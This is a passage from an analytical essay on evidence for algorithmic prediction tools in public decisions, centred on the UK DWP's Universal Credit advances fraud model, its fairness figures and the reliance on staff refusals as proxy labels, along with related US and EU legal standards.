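4. When nobody can prove either method right, it is reasonable to use the one that has passed more checks.

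The agency should therefore use the model.

The first premise is hard to deny in a courtroom, where a judge must either release or detain the defendant. A child protection hotline can't avoid deciding either, because leaving a call uninvestigated is also a decision. But the need for a decision doesn't settle how to make it. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They also suggest published categories, such as the age groups and occupations that had priority for COVID-19 vaccines in the US. People could understand and debate those categories, and could work out when their turn would come. Neither alternative suits every case, and Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery may be wrong for bail, where equal treatment matters more.

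Decades of research support the second premise. According to Liu and colleagues, who reviewed how prediction tools work inside institutions, statistical models usually match or beat human experts in direct comparisons. People are also inconsistent and may not be able to state their goal. However, these comparisons must score the model and the expert against the same outcome. If that outcome is re-arrest, the comparison favours a model trained on re-arrest over a judge trying to assess danger.

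A tool also seldom replaces the human, so the useful comparison is between staff with the tool and staff without it. Liu and colleagues describe a study of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges became more lenient overall, but white defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same risk level. Testing the score alone would not have predicted this.

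Checks that could have exposed a serious flaw give the third premise some support, and requiring perfect evidence would rule out human decisions too. But the developer often chooses the checks. Epic, a US healthcare software company, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wang and colleagues report that an outside study later found an AUC of 0.63. Liu and colleagues note that the tool had missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. Researchers could discover this because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. There is no comparable record of child maltreatment that would reveal whether a tool for predicting it was equally poor.

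Coston and colleagues argue that the justified use of a tool requires at least validity, reliability, and agreement with the values of the people it affects. Using a tool could therefore be unjustified even if it passed every test of validity. They also criticise checklists of steps to complete before release, because these assume that the tool will be deployed. Their alternative starts with whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all. Staff describe what they would ask an oracle about the future, then compare that with the outcomes in their data.

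The fourth premise is about the burden of proof, and Wang and colleagues reverse it. They examined tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they selected eight consequential examples, including COMPAS and the Allegheny child-welfare score, and tested each against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
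- The proxy may not match the target.
- The training data may not resemble the people the tool will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- A real right to contest decisions would use up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case and concluded that such tools are illegitimate unless their developers can answer all seven.

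The evidence for this general claim is uneven. For a life-insurance tool, all seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. Eight prominent examples also cannot represent every tool. A presumption against new tools favors an agency's current practice, even if that practice is worse than the new tool. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

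Their account is more persuasive on how heavy the burden should be, which depends on how severe the consequences are, whether the person can go elsewhere, and whether the decision grants an opportunity or imposes a burden. A rejected job applicant can usually apply to another employer, but a defendant cannot choose another court. The fourth premise omits what people other than the agency have at stake in the choice between two unproven methods. When wrong decisions can take away people's liberty or income, the agency needs evidence of how often that will happen, which a list of passed checks may not provide.

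### Uses that require less evidence

There are several options between fully using a tool and banning it that either reduce the harm of its errors or help reveal them.

An agency could use the score only to offer help. A hospital that offers extra care to a healthy patient wastes some money, but the patient can decline. However, people the tool misses do not get that help. The cost-based health score was used to offer help, and its errors kept sick Black patients out of the programme. An offer can also be hard to refuse when it comes from an agency that can remove a child.

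A randomised trial can measure the effect of using a tool by giving the score to some staff, offices or cases and not others, then comparing outcomes. Georgia State University ran a six-year trial of an advising programme based on student data, and Liu and colleagues report that the programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In an earlier trial, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, so even accurate recommendations would have had little effect.

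A trial still needs an outcome, and fraud is harder to record than graduation. Suppose offices with a fraud score refuse 300 of 10,000 claims and offices without it refuse 200. The score may have helped staff find 100 more frauds, or led them to refuse 100 more honest people. Researchers would need an outcome that both groups record in the same way and that the score cannot influence. Even then, the trial would show the average effect, not which claimants the offices had wrongly refused.

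The agency could also pay for better labels on a random sample. Investigators might spend a day on each selected claim, checking bank records and interviewing the claimant, without knowing what the classifier had reported. If 86 percent of flags are wrong, a random sample of 400 flagged claims would estimate that share to within about 3.4 percentage points. Missed fraud is much harder to measure. In the example with 2 percent fraud, only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 400 would contain about two of them. Estimating the share of flags that are wrong is therefore relatively cheap, so the agency has less excuse for not knowing it.

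These labels are still proxies, because it is easier to prove that a statement was false than that the claimant meant to deceive. The method also fails for some targets, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so an agency has to weigh the value of the information against the intrusion.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only for people who know a decision was wrong and have the means to challenge it. If a tenth of the 980 wrongly flagged claimants appealed and all of them won, 882 errors would remain. Appellants aren't a random sample, so their success rate is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Wang and colleagues cite as a failure of contestability, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud.

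How much an appeal helps also depends on what the model is estimating. A claimant accused of hiding income can produce payslips, but a defendant with a high risk score has no comparable evidence about the next two years and can at most show that the court entered the wrong criminal record. The Houston teachers could not even check whether their scores had been calculated correctly.

Finally, the agency could abstain when the evidence does not settle a case. Suppose it considers refusing an honest claim nine times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. It should then refuse only if the chance of fraud is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. In the earlier example with two classifiers and a caseworker, a claim flagged only by the classifiers had a 96 percent chance of being fraudulent if their errors were independent, and a 48 percent chance if they shared errors to the degree assumed there. An agency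 that cannot rule out either possibility cannot tell whether the chance of fraud is above 90 percent, so it should not refuse the claim on this evidence.

Abstaining from a decision still affects the claimant, who needs an answer. If the agency stops payment while it investigates, an honest claimant bears the cost of the uncertainty. If it pays in the meantime, the agency bears that cost instead, and it also has the power to gather more evidence.

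### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses several of these safeguards. Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department began using such a model in 2021–22 and trained it on past claims and fraud referrals.

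The target is fraud, which requires intent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes DWP's proxy for fraud as any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. DWP's own fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), instead counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refuses to pay. Under either description, a claimant who misunderstood a question could count as a fraudster.

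The department's case for the model starts from the first premise of the argument above, that it must act on fraud and that checking everyone's evidence would slow payments to all. The department estimates that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random check. Staff receive both high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and are not told the risk rating or whether the model made the referral. This is a good design because staff cannot simply defer to the score.

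DWP says that the comparison sample behind the 2.9 figure combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group. If half the sample had been high-risk, its refusal rate would have been at least half the rate for high-risk requests, and the ratio of the high-risk rate to the sample's rate could not have exceeded 2.

The assessment gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, so it doesn't show how many referrals were wrong. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million out of £800 million, or at most 7.5 percent. If the share of fraudulent requests was also at most 7.5 percent, and the model was almost three times as good as chance, then no more than about 22 percent of its referrals were fraudulent and roughly 78 percent or more were legitimate.

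The assessment also compares groups. The first column of figures below shows how likely the model was to refer a request, relative to the comparison group. The second shows how likely staff were to refuse a request the model had referred.

| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
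| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to refuse them after referral. They were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to face a referral that staff judged unfounded. Groups can also be treated unequally when their refusal rates after referral are similar. Non-UK nationals were refused at about the same rate as UK nationals after referral, but the model referred them 2.27 times as often, so it also wrongly referred them about 2.27 times as often.

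DWP treats the two columns as consistent if both figures are above 1 or both are below it, and regards consistency as a sign of a good outcome. The result for couples met this standard even though a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal as a referral of a single person, which means the model's warnings were much less reliable for couples. DWP did accept that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals were inconsistent, and said it would retrain the model.

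All these figures assume that staff decided every request correctly. Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests, of which 200 are fraudulent, and staff refuse 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and 10 percent of the honest ones. They refuse 180 fraudulent requests and 80 honest ones, and the department records 260 correct referrals. When the reviewer's decision is also the label, each wrongful refusal makes the model look more accurate, even though DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard".

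Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's equality questions. The assessment therefore does not cover race, sex or disability as the law defines it.

The harm from a wrong referral is often small. When staff approved a referred request, the median delay was one day, and a refusal does not end the claim for Universal Credit itself. But the median does not show how long the longest delays were, and the department did not estimate how many honest people staff refused. In its transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department says that claimants can appeal as usual, with no separate process for the model. Staff don't know which referrals came from the model, which makes the comparison more reliable but also makes the model harder to challenge, because they cannot tell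 a claimant that a score led to the check.

The department published these results only after pressure. Its annual report had said that an earlier fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns, but omitted the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. A freedom of information request later revealed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough" to understand the impact of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

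In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the requested figures. The answer may be literally true if a check on an advance is not a fraud investigation, but the share of wrong referrals remains unknown. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review. Staff will again make every decision.

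### What the law asks for

US employment law has a long-established standard for validity evidence. Federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. If a test or other hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group, the guidelines ask the employer to show that it is valid. They describe three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related evidence shows that scores are statistically related to job performance.
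- Content evidence shows that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a trait that matters for the job.

These categories match much of what measurement theory recommends, but they do not remove its difficulties. Criterion-related evidence needs a measure of performance, often a supervisor's rating, which may share a bias with the hiring tool. Whether an employer must provide evidence also depends on adverse impact. Under a common rule of thumb, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A tool that chose applicants at random would normally pass this test, so the employer might never have to show that it measures anything.

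The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of systems for high-risk uses, which include hiring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, consider what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits.

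The duty to consider what the data measure could require a developer to justify using a proxy. But Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules do not define how developers should detect and reduce bias in practice. A developer could report high accuracy in predicting re-arrest, using data that represent every neighbourhood, and still have a poor measure of crime.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a rule that might work better when labels are poor. Large differences in errors or outcomes between groups would create a presumption that the agency must disclose more, which the agency could rebut by justifying the pattern. Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies can publish error rates without helping anyone cheat or exposing trade secrets. Under such a rule, DWP would have to explain the 2.80 for older claimants and release the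 rates behind it, even if the figure did not prove discrimination. The rule would miss a bias that affected the model and the staff equally, because their agreement would hide it.

### How compliance records come to stand for validity

An agency that follows rules like these produces documents that others may later cite as evidence that the tool works. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this problem in automated driving. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves automated mode. Commentators could use the reports to rank companies by safety, but a company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre. The state's motor vehicle department says that the reports are not comparisons between companies.

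Every figure in such a report can be correct. The mistake comes when someone uses it to answer a question that it was not collected to answer. Lin and colleagues recommend setting out six things before interpreting operational data as a comparison. Their list also helps to interpret DWP's claim that its model is 2.9 times as effective as a random check:

| What to set out | DWP's comparison |
|---|---|
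| Capability claimed | Finding fraudulent requests for advances |
| Outcome measured | Refusal by a member of staff |
| Opportunities for the outcome | Requests that the model scored |
| Conditions of use | One year of requests, before DWP retrained the model |
| How the data arose | Staff reviewed requests without knowing the risk rating |
| Comparison | A random sample of requests |

The evidence supports the claim that the model is more efficient than random selection at finding requests that staff will refuse. It doesn't establish that most referrals are correct, that refused claimants committed fraud, or that the retrained model performs as well.

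A regulator has already relied on these records. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. It announced in August, in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), that it would take no further action. It cited DWP's fairness assessment and reports by the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner's Office, and noted that the department had published a transparency record. The IMA concluded that the EU citizens it protects were "not at any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage" from the model.

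The IMA had visited DWP and seen classified material, so it may have had better evidence than it could publish. But its main stated reason was that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. As Ceccon and colleagues explain, other features can still stand in for a characteristic that has been removed from a model. In the fairness assessment that the IMA cited, the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals. That group includes many people outside the IMA's remit, and the IMA may not count a referral that ends in payment as a disadvantage. Its published reasons address neither point.

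Documents that share a source can look like convergent evidence. The fairness assessment and the transparency record both come from DWP, and any outside body that accepts staff refusals as proof of fraud will make the same error. Procedures may not prompt anyone to question the proxy either. Coston and colleagues found that the UK government's Data Ethics Framework, a self-assessment for public bodies, covered bias in the data but not proxy outcomes. An official could complete it honestly without considering whether refused claims are in fact fraudulent.
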